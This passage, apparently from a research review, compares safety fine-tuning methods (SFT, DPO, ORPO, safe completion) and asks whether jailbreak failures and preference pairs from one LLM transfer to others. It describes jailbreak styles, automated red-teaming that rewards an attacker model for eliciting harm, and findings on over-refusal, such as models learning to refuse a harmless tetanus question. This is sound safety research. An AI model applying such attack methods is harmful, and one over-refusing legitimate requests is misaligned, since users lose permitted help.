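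Qwen's pattern also existed before the tuning. StrongREJECT contains equal numbers of prompts of seven kinds, two of which are encoded. Qwen's base model had an ASR above 70% on both encoded kinds and 33.3% overall, so its average on the other five was below 19%. Qwen may have learned to read encoded text from its corpus, since a model that can't decode a request can't give a harmful answer to it. Its architecture, tokenizer or particular pretraining run could also be responsible.

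With only 60 prompts of each kind and one tuned model per method, smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Training objectives on harmless tasks

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, studied how different training objectives erode safety that a model already has. They started from chat models and fine-tuned them on harmless tasks, such as school mathematics, with the same task data and optimization settings each time. They compared SFT, DPO and ORPO with three modified forms of SFT:

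- **Drift penalty.** The objective penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour.
- **Control label.** Each prompt starts with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe".
- **Inoculation prompting.** Some training prompts explicitly ask for bad behaviour, so that the model learns to associate it with being asked.

The researchers plotted ASR against mathematical ability for five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. After 25,000 tokens of training, the results clustered by model, so the training objective had made little difference. After 400,000 tokens they had begun to cluster by objective, and SFT and DPO had the worst trade-off between safety and ability. If safety tuning works similarly, a small dataset would leave most of a model's existing weaknesses in place, whichever method the developer used.

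The objectives differed modestly on average. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, the ASR averaged over all amounts of training was 6.8% with ORPO, 8.5% with SFT and 9.1% with DPO. The drift penalty, which Vennemeyer and colleagues describe as protective, had the highest average, 11.5%. On engineering, legal and cybersecurity tasks, all six objectives averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two points.

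ORPO and DPO also used unsafe answers as rejected examples, which ordinary SFT did not. These examples could explain why ORPO did better than SFT, but not why it did better than DPO.

### Training on the request or on the answer

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI compared two kinds of safety training under closer control. They trained two models with the same architecture, pretraining corpus and general tuning recipe. One model learned to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. The other learned safe completion, which means helping as far as possible without giving dangerous detail.

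In safe-completion training, a reward model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and the reward is the product of the two scores. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal that scores 0.1 and 1 gets a reward of 0.1, and a refusal that offers a safe alternative might score 0.6 and 1 and get 0.6. The model therefore learns to prefer refusals that offer a safe alternative.

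The researchers tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. An automatic grader rated the safe-completion model safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The two models were about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model's safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

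Human reviewers also compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30%. They also rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's answers as clearly unsafe.

Yuan and colleagues found a larger safety gap between two released models, OpenAI's o3 (85%) and GPT-5 (90%). OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe completion and o3 with refusal training, but the models also differed in architecture, data and general ability, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the tuning method.

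The controlled pair is good evidence that the tuning method affects safety when architecture and corpus stay the same. But the share of safe answers rose by only three points, and the researchers compared just one model of each kind. The larger change was in how the models responded to risky requests.

This change makes weaknesses harder to measure, because a vulnerability profile based on refusals would count safe partial answers as failures. It also affects the use of borrowed data, because training on a dataset of blunt refusals teaches a model a different response from the one that safe completion rewards, even if both use the same prompts.

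### How much to credit to architecture

None of these comparisons varied architecture alone, so they can't show how large its effect is. The best evidence for an effect is that refusal relied on different components in Llama, Gemma and Qwen after similar tuning. The arrangement of layers and attention heads could plausibly influence this, but so could anything the base models learned in pretraining.

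The evidence that architecture explains failures on particular prompts is even weaker. Models with the same architecture can have very different failure rates after different tuning. Even when the architecture, corpus and tuning data are the same, models from separate pretraining runs fail on partly different prompts. Changing only the order of the tuning examples has little effect on which prompts a model fails on.

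A developer therefore can't tell whether a safety dataset will suit a new model just by comparing the new model's architecture with the source model's. Llama and Qwen can respond differently to the same safety-tuning procedure, but that alone doesn't show whether their architectures cause the difference.

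## Training prompts chosen because one model failed on them

A developer who wants a model to refuse more jailbreak prompts usually starts by testing it on a large collection of them. They can then train it on the whole collection or only on the prompts the model answered unsafely. Training only on those prompts makes sense for the model that was tested, but it is less clear that another model should train on the same selection.

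### The case for keeping only failures, and the case against

Suppose a model refuses 8,000 of 10,000 harmful prompts. Its behaviour only has to change on the other 2,000, and training on those alone takes a fifth as much compute as training on all 10,000. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the 8,000 adds little, because the model already gives refusals a high probability on those prompts.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) measures change from the starting model, so it initially gives prompts the model already refuses the same weight as prompts the model answers. When the model fails on a prompt, its unsafe answer can also serve as the rejected answer that DPO needs.

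The main argument against choosing prompts this way is that some failures are accidents. A model that fails on a prompt one time in five may happen to fail in the developer's test, and other failures are peculiar to one pretraining run. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, about 61% of reliable jailbreaks carried over between runs. If two models fail equally often, a dataset of one model's failures would miss about 39% of the other's reliable jailbreaks.

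A set of failures also lacks examples of when to answer, because it contains only requests that the model should refuse.

### The Egida study

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues chose training prompts that a model had failed on, and tested this method on four released models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B. Meta and Alibaba had already trained these models with SFT and DPO, so the study measured the effect of a further round of DPO.

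The researchers gathered 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets and sorted them by hand into 27 topics. They put each request into 20 jailbreak styles, two of which required a language model to rewrite the request. After they removed the cases where that model refused, their dataset, Egida, had 61,830 prompts, including the plain requests.

No topic or style appeared in both training and testing. The training prompts covered violent crime, cybercrime, sexual content, hate, fake news and self-harm, in 11 styles. The test prompts covered illegal weapons and drugs, non-violent crime and health, in nine other styles, including the two that had drawn the most unsafe answers from the original models. Seven of the nine were variants from one tool, so the test was somewhat less varied than it sounds.

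Each model then answered the training prompts, and the researchers kept the prompts that got an unsafe answer. They paired each unsafe answer, as the rejected one, with a chosen answer from one of two unrelated models. The four resulting datasets held between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs.

Training lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on the unseen topics and styles by 10 to 30 points. Most of the gain came within the first 2,000 examples, except in Qwen 7B, which improved steadily with more data. The longest training runs would have cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one at cloud prices.

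The most effective jailbreak styles differed from model to model, even within a family. The styles that work best on Llama 8B are therefore a poor guide to which work best on Llama 70B. Yet every model became more resistant to styles it had never trained on.

The researchers also varied how many topics and styles the training set covered, but this made no significant difference. The number of examples mattered more. If a model learns about as much from a few styles as from a dozen, it is probably learning something fairly general, and the exact choice of failures may not matter much. This is only weak evidence, because all of the examples were the model's own failures.

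### Why Llama improved faster than Qwen

Before the extra training, the larger models were safer than the smaller ones. Afterwards, safety depended more on model family than on size. With 1,000 examples, Llama 8B became safer than Qwen 72B.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suspect that pretraining choices explain this, but found nothing in the two companies' technical reports to support a specific explanation. Both companies had pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens and used DPO before release.

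The experiment can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of its training data, because each model trained on its own failures. Llama may learn refusal more easily, or its failures may make better training data. The training settings also differed by model size. The small models updated their weights after every 8 examples, while the large ones updated after every 64 and used a learning rate ten times as high. A thousand examples therefore gave Llama 8B 125 updates and Qwen 72B about 16. Comparing Llama and Qwen models of similar size removes the difference in settings, but not the difference in training data.

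Llama's gains also came with more over-refusal. Llama 70B became the safest of the four models, but after nearly 4,000 examples it refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts on each of two tests. The other three models' refusal rates on harmless prompts stayed roughly stable. The researchers also built much larger training sets by adding prompts from other sources. With 50,000 examples, Llama 8B refused up to 35% of the harmless prompts on one test and 70% on a harder one. Qwen 72B hardly changed even with 100,000 examples.

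So Llama may appear to respond well to safety training partly because it is more likely to refuse any request. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which can also occur in helpful answers.

They also tried replacing some of the failures with general preference pairs. Every mixture gave a less safe model than failures alone, and they advise against mixing. But they report only attack success for these mixtures, and general preference pairs differ from harmless requests that look harmful. A developer who cares about over-refusal has good reason to include such requests, which nearly eliminated it in *WildTeaming at Scale* while raising the attack success rate only slightly.

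### The test that the Egida datasets would allow

In the main experiments, no model was trained on another model's failures or on an equal number of prompts chosen without regard to failure. Any 2,000 refusal examples might therefore have produced nearly the same 10-to-30-point gain.

The researchers released all four datasets, so a swap test could train every model on every model's failures in 16 runs. Cutting each dataset to 2,153 pairs would equalize their sizes and still leave enough data for most of the gain. The training would cost less than $200 at the study's prices. Testing would take more computing time than training, since the original study spent 1,029 hours on safety tests and 45 on training.

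Swapping whole datasets would change the rejected answers as well as the prompts. Using the datasets for SFT would avoid this. Egida pairs each request with the same safe answer in all four datasets, so only the selection of prompts would differ.

In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Gemma models on the Qwen 7B set pooled with four other datasets. The set supplied only 6,410 of about 259,000 pairs, so its own effect can't be isolated, and the experiment wasn't a swap test. They also describe the pairs as the work of strong teacher models such as Qwen 7B, but Qwen supplied only the unsafe answers.

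Their results show why a random baseline matters. They compared several ways of choosing 30,000 pairs from the pool, including their own method, which selects pairs that differ from one another in the model's internal representations. On Llama 3.1 8B, training on random pairs lowered the ASR on 200 WildJailbreak prompts from 51.0% to 7.0%. Their method lowered it to 3.5%, a difference of seven prompts. Selection mattered much more on Llama 3.2 3B, where the average ASR on four tests was 25.4% before training, 18.9% after training on random pairs and 3.4% after training on the selected ones.

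*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) also selects for variety, using models' internal features to choose 2,400 examples. It reports that this data gave two model families a better balance of safety and usefulness than existing datasets did, and concludes that the data generalizes beyond the models used to choose it. Neither study selects examples because a model failed on them, but both suggest that varied data can help more than one model.

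### Prompts found by attacking a small model

Automated red-teaming provides a more direct test of failures borrowed from another model. An attacking language model learns to write prompts that make a target language model give unsafe answers, and earns a reward whenever a judge marks the target's answer as harmful. The attacker tends to find one kind of prompt that works and repeat it with small changes.

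In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by periodically fine-tuning the attacked model to refuse the prompts found so far. They then started again with a fresh attacker, which had to look for other weaknesses. The final collection therefore contained failures of the original model and of several fine-tuned versions.

The source model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The researchers took 1,024 prompts from each search method and used them to fine-tune the source model and nine larger Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Each model wrote its own refusals for training, so the larger models reused only the prompts. The researchers then tested every model on prompts that each of the methods had generated by attacking the source model. The table shows how often the models gave safe answers.

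| Training prompts | Source model | Average of the nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Written from a few examples, with no search for failures | 49.2% | 75.3% |
| Found by three ordinary searches | 87.7% to 89.3% | 72.7% to 76.6% |
| Found by searching and repairing in turn | 99.3% | 98.6% |

For the source model, this is strong evidence for selecting failures. Before training, it already answered 98.6% of the prompts in the first row safely, and training on them raised its overall rate of safe answers only from 45.6% to 49.2%. Training on its failures nearly doubled the rate.

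For the other nine models, failures from the ordinary searches were no better on average than prompts written without any search, so the benefit of these narrow collections seems to have been specific to the source model. The more varied collection helped all ten models about equally. Whether one model's failures are useful to another may depend on how varied they are.

Results varied widely around the averages. One ordinary search produced a set that raised Llama 3.1 8B to 99.7% but left Llama 3.2 3B at 56.2%, and repeated runs often differed by more than ten points. The test also favoured the broad collection, since some test prompts came from the same search as the collection. Because every test prompt came from attacks on the source model, the results don't show whether borrowed prompts fixed the weaknesses specific to each target model.

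Over-refusal may also explain some of the improvement. Yun and colleagues found that the source model did no worse on six tests of general ability, but they didn't test harmless prompts that look harmful. One of their example "attack" prompts is a question about the treatment of choice for tetanus. A model trained on such examples learns to refuse an ordinary medical question.

### Earlier tests with reading questions

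Well before chat models were common, researchers asked whether training on one model's failures helps another model. They mostly worked on reading comprehension, in which a model reads a paragraph and answers a question by picking out a phrase from it. The usual score, F1, measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added distracting text to the end of each paragraph. One kind was a grammatical sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. These sentences cut the average score across sixteen models from 75.4 to 36.4. The other kind was a string of ten words, usually gibberish, that a computer search had tuned against one model.

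The grammatical sentences also lowered the scores of models they weren't chosen against. Sentences chosen because a model called Match-LSTM failed on them lowered the score of another model, BiDAF, from 75.5 to 40.3, not far from the 34.3 it scored on sentences chosen against it. The gibberish was much more specific to the model it was tuned against. BiDAF scored 57.1 on strings tuned against Match-LSTM, compared with 4.8 on strings tuned against BiDAF itself.

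Jia and Liang then retrained BiDAF with a grammatical distracting sentence added to every training paragraph, whether or not the original model would have failed on it. Its score on that attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distracting sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start and changed the false answers it contained, the retrained model scored only 39.2, against 34.3 without the retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence. Training data can evidently be too narrow even when it wasn't chosen for one model's failures.

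Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, came much closer to a swap test. They asked crowdworkers to write questions that a model, answering live, would get wrong, and kept only the questions it did get wrong. They collected 10,000 training questions in this way for each of three models, BiDAF and the stronger BERT and RoBERTa. For comparison, they took 10,000 ordinary questions about the same passages. The table gives the F1 scores of BERT and RoBERTa on new questions that the same kind of model had got wrong.

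| Training questions | BERT, on questions that beat BERT | RoBERTa, on questions that beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.3 | 22.1 |
| Beat BiDAF | 48.8 | 39.9 |
| Beat BERT | 47.9 | 38.8 |
| Beat RoBERTa | 45.9 | 41.0 |

BERT and RoBERTa improved almost as much from training on questions the other model had failed as from training on questions they had failed themselves. Compared with training on ordinary questions, they gained an average of 19.8 points from their own failures and 17.7 from each other's. The difference of about two points may overstate the model-specific benefit, because the test questions came from the same collection as the model's own training questions.

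Some of the failures were specific to a single training run. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a new random seed, it gave exactly the right answer to 19.7% of the questions that the original model had failed. The figure for RoBERTa was 15.7%. They suggest collecting questions against several models at once, so that the dataset depends less on any one of them.

The questions a model failed on were not always its best training data. BiDAF scored lower on the kind of question it had failed on after training on such questions (11.6) than after training on ordinary ones (15.7), apparently because it was too weak to learn from them. RoBERTa did learn from its own failures, but it then scored 72.1 on ordinary questions, compared with 80.0 after training on BiDAF's failures and 82.8 after training on ordinary questions. Adding a large set of ordinary questions to the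 training data eliminated this drop.

Collecting data over repeated rounds can make it more useful, as in the later work on red-teaming. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, 2021) collected 20 rounds of data for a related task, deciding whether a statement follows from a paragraph. One group of workers wrote statements with no model present, another tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. Over the first four rounds, training on the statements written with no model present gave the most accurate model, but by the end, training on those written against the retrained model did.

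The researchers then trained a newer model, ALBERT, on each of the three datasets to check whether the data was too specific to RoBERTa. ALBERT's accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with the ordinary statements, 84.6% with those written against the fixed model and 85.8% with those written against the updated one. RoBERTa's failures helped ALBERT, but ordinary statements about the same ten paragraphs were enough to produce 14.0 of the 16.7 points gained. On two tests with other material, none of the three datasets gave a clear advantage.

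### Whether reading predicts refusal

Bartolo and colleagues see no reason in principle why other tasks should give different results. Chang and colleagues' results on refusal are partly consistent with this view, since the jailbreak prompts that worked best on one model worked almost as often on models from other pretraining runs.

But the reading models had all learned their task from the same dataset, so they probably had the same gaps. Chat models from different companies have had different safety tuning, and in Chang and colleagues' study, new safety data had a larger effect than a new pretraining run on where a model failed. A safety dataset built from Qwen's failures may therefore suit Llama less well than a dataset built from BERT's failures suited RoBERTa.

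Egida also found failures differently. The crowdworkers wrote new questions in response to a model's mistakes, and the results were harder in general. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the ordinary questions, but for only 8% of those BiDAF got wrong. Egida filtered a fixed pool of prompts, which doesn't make any prompt harder and can keep a prompt that the model failed on once by chance.

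A chat model can score well on safety by refusing every prompt, whichever model's failures it trained on. Reading comprehension has no such shortcut because each question needs its own answer. Safety data collected from one model's failures could therefore seem to transfer to other models better than it does.

A developer with access to the original pool of prompts doesn't need to reuse a selection based on another model's failures. The Egida release includes all 61,830 prompts and a safe answer for each, so a developer can run a new model on the training portion and keep the prompts it fails on. This takes some computing time but no new writing. Reusing another model's selection makes more sense when the original pool is unavailable or when, as in red-teaming, finding the prompts took most of the effort.

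## Preference pairs that contain another model's answers

For direct preference optimization (DPO), a developer can take the chosen and rejected answers from the model being trained, from other models, or from both. Wang and colleagues trained six small models with GPT-4o's refusals as the chosen answers. The models turned out far less safe than when they trained on their own answers, even though GPT-4o probably writes better refusals than a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model.

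### What DPO rewards

For each pair, DPO computes a margin m and converts it into a loss, which training then lowers:

m = β × [log(π(chosen) ÷ π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) ÷ π₀(rejected))]

loss = −log σ(m)

Here π(chosen) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole chosen answer, and π₀(chosen) is the probability that the frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. π(rejected) and π₀(rejected) are the same quantities for the rejected answer. The constant β, often 0.1, scales the effect of a change in probability, and σ is the S-shaped curve from the ORPO loss.

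At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. A margin of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.474. A margin of 4 gives a loss of 0.018, and the pair then affects the model's updates about one twenty-eighth as strongly as it did at the start.

A margin of 4 requires only modest changes in token probabilities. If β is 0.1 and both answers are 100 tokens long, the model can reach that margin by making each token of the chosen answer 22% more probable and each token of the rejected answer 18% less probable.

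The formula has no term for harm. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer and a 7B model wrote every rejected one, the model in training can widen the margin on almost every pair by favouring GPT-4o's typical phrasing. Once the loss is near zero, further training on the pairs does little to teach the model which requests are harmful.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much a stylistic habit gives away when one fixed model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. If the habit appears in a share p of the first model's answers and a share q of the second's, someone who looks only at that habit can identify the chosen answer with an accuracy of

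½ + ½ × |p − q|

For example, if one model uses numbered lists in 80% of its answers and the other in 20%, lists alone are enough to identify the chosen answer 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. If a judge instead picks the better answer from a varied pool of models, lists appear about equally often in chosen and rejected answers, unless better answers contain more lists.

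### Seven kinds of pair

Wang and colleagues compared seven ways of building preference pairs for six models of 7B or 8B parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first fine-tuned each base model on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 safety examples. They then ran DPO with the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and the same training settings for every kind of pair.

In three of the seven kinds of preference pair, the rejected answer was the model's own and the chosen answer came from GPT-4o, a larger model or the original dataset. In another three, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a set. The set held several answers from the model itself, answers from all six small models, or answers from those six plus GPT-4o and four larger models. The last kind was the dataset's original pairs, which the paper calls human-labelled, although Alpaca models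 wrote the answers.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after training for three of the models and the average for all six.

| Chosen and rejected answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the model's own | 16% | 3% | 29% | 14% |
| Best and worst from eleven models | 30% | 5% | 39% | 22% |
| Original pairs from the dataset | 27% | 25% | 41% | 26% |
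| Best and worst from six small models | 26% | 17% | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-4o's over the model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% | 54% |
| A larger model's over the model's own | 50% | 62% | 68% | 55% |
| The dataset's preferred answer over the model's own | 64% | 56% | 68% | 57% |

A model's own answers gave the lowest ASR in all six cases. The researchers repeated the experiment with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF and reached the same conclusion.

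Wang and colleagues also built the pairs from 10,000 general prompts and tested the resulting models on five tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each model's average score differed by at most two points between kinds of pair. They conclude that the choice of answers matters specifically for safety. But some individual scores changed more. Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 47% on a broad knowledge test after training on the original general dataset, but 37% after training on pairs with GPT-4o's answers. On a test of common falsehoods, it scored 39% with the original dataset and 50% with GPT-4o's answers.

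### What caused the difference

The starting models, prompts and training settings were the same throughout, so the choice of pairs very likely caused the 40-point gap between training on the model's own answers and training on GPT-4o's. The gap is far too large to be noise, even though the test used only 100 prompts from AdvBench, a public list of plainly worded harmful requests.

Smaller gaps are less certain. On three of the six models, the ASR with the model's own answers was only two or three prompts better than with the pool of eleven models. Which of the two does better also depends on how failures are counted. When the researchers calculated ASR by searching for stock refusal phrases, the pool did better, averaging 36% against 54% for the model's own answers. A phrase search misses refusals in unusual wording, so GPT-4o's judgement is probably the better guide, but one judge and 100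 prompts aren't enough to confirm an eight-point difference.

GPT-4o also gave its worst score to some answers that contained little real help. In one published example, a user asked for a script to exploit software, and the model described what the script should do but wrote no code. But the three worst kinds of pair also came last in the phrase search, so that part of the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o's scores.

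Comparing GPT-4o's answers with the model's own has a further problem. In the three worst kinds of pair, the model's own answer was always rejected because of its source, even when it was a good refusal. These models had already trained on 50,000 safety examples, so some of their answers probably were refusals, and DPO would then have made those refusals less likely. In the four better kinds, a reward model or annotators compared the answers.

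The worst pairs may therefore have failed because another model wrote the chosen answers, because many of the labels were wrong, or both. Wang and colleagues describe versions in which a reward model chooses between GPT-4o's answer and the model's own, but they omit these from their full table of results. The fairest comparison in the table is between the model's own answers and the two pools, because the same kind of reward model labelled all three. That gap is 8 to 14 points, much less than 40.

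### How easily the answers can be told apart

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to superficial differences between chosen and rejected answers. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps with GPT-4o's answers, but stayed fairly high and fell slowly with the model's own. They also trained a simple linear classifier to separate chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, but its scores for the model's own best and worst answers overlapped.

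Across all six models and seven kinds of pair, the ASR was lowest when the classifier separated the answers in a pair moderately well. The ASR was high when the classifier separated them easily. It was also worse when the classifier could hardly separate them, perhaps because the chosen answers in those pairs weren't reliably safer.

This is only an association. The pairs that were easiest to separate were also the ones labelled by source, so wrong labels could explain the same pattern. To show that separability causes the damage, an experiment would have to vary separability while keeping label accuracy fixed.

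The researchers tried to remove three obvious differences from the pairs that contrast the dataset's preferred answers with the model's own. The ASR was 51% before any change. Matching the average length of chosen and rejected answers gave 49%, removing stray formatting gave 60%, and keeping only pairs in which both answers were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. If the model exploited a superficial cue, it was not any one of these three alone.

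It's also odd that a shortcut would make a model less safe. In a correct safety pair, the chosen answer is often a refusal and the rejected one isn't, so a classifier can separate them by detecting phrases like "I can't help with that". A model that learned only this shortcut would refuse too much, and its attack success rate (ASR) would fall. A harmful shortcut would have to rely on some other difference between GPT-4o's writing and a small model's.

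*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a different explanation for poor safety training with DPO. The paper argues that a model may understand one answer in a pair much better than the other, for instance when the safe answer is short and strict and the unsafe one is detailed. The model may then memorize one side of the data and learn too little from the other.

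### Separating the author from the label

The closest thing to a clean test comes from general chat. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) generated answers to 60,000 prompts and trained three small models on different pairings of them. One comparison kept the same pairs, each with one answer from Google's Gemma 2 9B and one from Mistral 7B, and changed only the labels. Either a reward model picked the better answer, or Gemma's answer was always labeled as chosen because Gemma was the stronger model.

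The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model, adjusted for length.

| Training pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Both answers from the model itself | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Both from Gemma | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Both from Mistral | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| One from each, labelled by the reward model | 14.1% | 20.0% |
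| One from each, Gemma's always chosen | 13.3% | 10.3% |

Labelling by source alone roughly halved the smaller model's score and left it below its starting point. The reward model had preferred Mistral's answer in about 30% of the pairs, so the fixed rule reversed many labels. Huang and Goyal also found consistent style differences between the two sources, such as more emojis in Gemma's answers, and the model picked up these differences. Both the wrong labels and the style differences could have contributed to the drop.

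Llama 2's own answers worked much better for it than any others, but Gemma's pairs worked slightly better for Llama 3.2 than its own. In chat, another model's answers can therefore be as good as the model's own, at least when both answers in each pair come from the same source.

Curci and colleagues also found that preference data from a fixed pair of models worked badly outside safety. They took the preference data for a 1B version of OLMo 2, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, and replaced the answers with those of one larger and one smaller model. The original data raised the model's average score on four tests by 4.8 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. Taking answers from more models recovered part of the gain for most of the models they trained, even without a judge.

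These results weaken Wang and colleagues' claim that the problem is specific to safety. Their five general tests may have been poor at detecting it.

### Attempts with safety data since 2025

The nearest replication on safety is *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese video company Bilibili. It compares two sources of refusals for a 1.9B chat model. In both versions, the rejected answer was the model's own. The chosen answer was either a refusal written by a person or one the model produced when instructed to refuse in a system prompt.

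Training on human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities, while training on its own refusals did not. According to the report, this happened because the model was unlikely to use the human wording, so training had to change the model a lot to produce it. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) similarly argues that safety pairs which ignore a model's natural way of answering reinforce refusals it would rarely produce.

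This supports using a model's own answers, but Bilibili's model refused too much, whereas Wang and colleagues' refused too little. Li and colleagues also give no figures for the comparison.

Using a model's own answers in preference pairs doesn't guarantee success. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests with DPO. One attempt paired the model's own refusals with its own harmful answers. By the end, the model favoured the chosen answer in nearly every training pair, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The other two attempts used pairs from outside sources.

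The margin measures how training changes the probabilities of two given answers, not what the model will write on its own. If training raises the probability of a refusal from one in a million to one in a thousand, the margin grows a lot but the model still almost never refuses. Menezes and colleagues eventually got the model to refuse 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals mixed with helpful answers.

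### The apparent conflict with Egida

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used almost exactly the kind of pair that did worst in Wang and colleagues' study. In Egida, Mistral or Phi wrote the chosen answer and the target model wrote the rejected one. Training on these pairs still lowered the attack success rate by 10 to 30 points.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the studies made different comparisons. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compared each model before and after training, and never tried the model's own refusals as chosen answers. Wang and colleagues compared different kinds of pairs, and gave no ASR for the models before DPO. If their Llama 3.1 model started with an ASR of, say, 80%, training on GPT-4o's answers would have lowered it to 56%, and training on the model's own answers to 16%. Both studies could then be right, and another model's answers would help,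 but less than the model's own. If the ASR started at 40%, GPT-4o's answers would have made the model less safe, and the difference from Egida would need an explanation.

Label quality is a plausible explanation. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues told Mistral and Phi to answer as harmlessly as possible, kept only the answers that Llama-Guard classed as safe, and reviewed them by hand. Llama-Guard had also classed every rejected answer as unsafe. Egida's labels therefore rarely train a model against refusing, whereas labels based only on which model wrote the answer can often do so.

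Egida is also evidence against blaming separability alone. Its chosen answers respond to the plain request, while many of its rejected answers follow the format used to disguise the request, such as computer code. A simple classifier could probably separate the two easily, although nobody has reported trying. If it can, then easily separated answers can still improve safety when the labels are right.

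The starting models also differed. Wang and colleagues' models had only just learned to refuse, while Egida's had already been through their developers' safety training, so DPO might only have needed to strengthen an existing tendency to refuse. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *When Do Model Internals Help?*. They trained three released chat models on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, in which neither answer came from the model being trained. The average ASR fell from 41.1% to 2.7% for a role-play jailbreak and from 28.8% to 1.7% for one that forbids the usual refusal phrases. Over-refusal rose from 20.5% to 27.7%.

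But these pairs resemble the dataset's original pairs in Wang and colleagues' study, which did fairly well even on freshly tuned models. Guan and colleagues didn't test the worst kind of pairs, in which another model's answer is always chosen over the model's own.

Evidence from chat suggests the opposite. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used one reward model to label both a model's own answers and answers from other models. Llama 3 8B, a released chat model, gained 9.5 points in win rate from its own answers and 3.1 from the others'. Zephyr, which had been through only SFT, gained 5.6 points from its own and 12.7 from the others'. The less developed model may have benefited more from outside answers because its own were too poor or too similar. This makes it less likely that fresh tuning explains the failures in Wang and colleagues' study, though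 training for helpfulness may require different data from training for safety.

Egida's training prompts also included jailbreaks, while PKU-SafeRLHF's were mostly plain requests. This could explain why models trained on Egida learned to resist disguised requests. It doesn't explain Wang and colleagues' results well, because their models were trained on plain requests and still failed on them. Guan and colleagues' models also became more resistant to jailbreaks without training on Egida's disguised prompts.

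The amount of training may matter more. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and made 3,750 updates (three passes through 10,000 pairs in batches of 8). Egida's small models trained at a fifth of that rate, and one pass through its largest set of 6,410 pairs takes about 800 updates. Longer training at a higher rate gives a model more chances to exploit a misleading cue or learn from wrong labels. However, the models that trained on their own answers used the same settings and became the safest, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

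Together, the missing baseline and the wrong labels seem the most plausible explanation. Adding the baseline may remove much of the conflict, and the chat experiments show directly that labelling answers by source can do harm.

### An experiment that would decide

A researcher could start with two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one newly tuned with Wang and colleagues' method and one released by Meta. Each would train on four sets of pairs with the same prompts. The chosen answers would come either from the model itself or from GPT-4o. The labels would either follow the answers' source or go through a safety check that keeps a pair only if the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one is unsafe.

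All eight runs should use the same number of pairs and the same learning rate. The researcher would test each model before and after training on plain requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. With sets the size of Egida's and three repeats, the training would cost less than $100 at that study's prices.

If GPT-4o's answers do badly only without the safety check, the labels are the cause, and developers can reuse another model's refusals after filtering the pairs. If the answers do badly only on the freshly tuned model, the starting point affects the results. If they remain clearly worse than the model's own answers in every version, the source of the answers itself affects the results, and developers should have each new model write its own refusals even when they borrow the prompts. A second set of runs at Egida's lower learning rate would show whether any of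 these effects appears only after heavy training.

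## Refusals and reasoning copied from a teacher model

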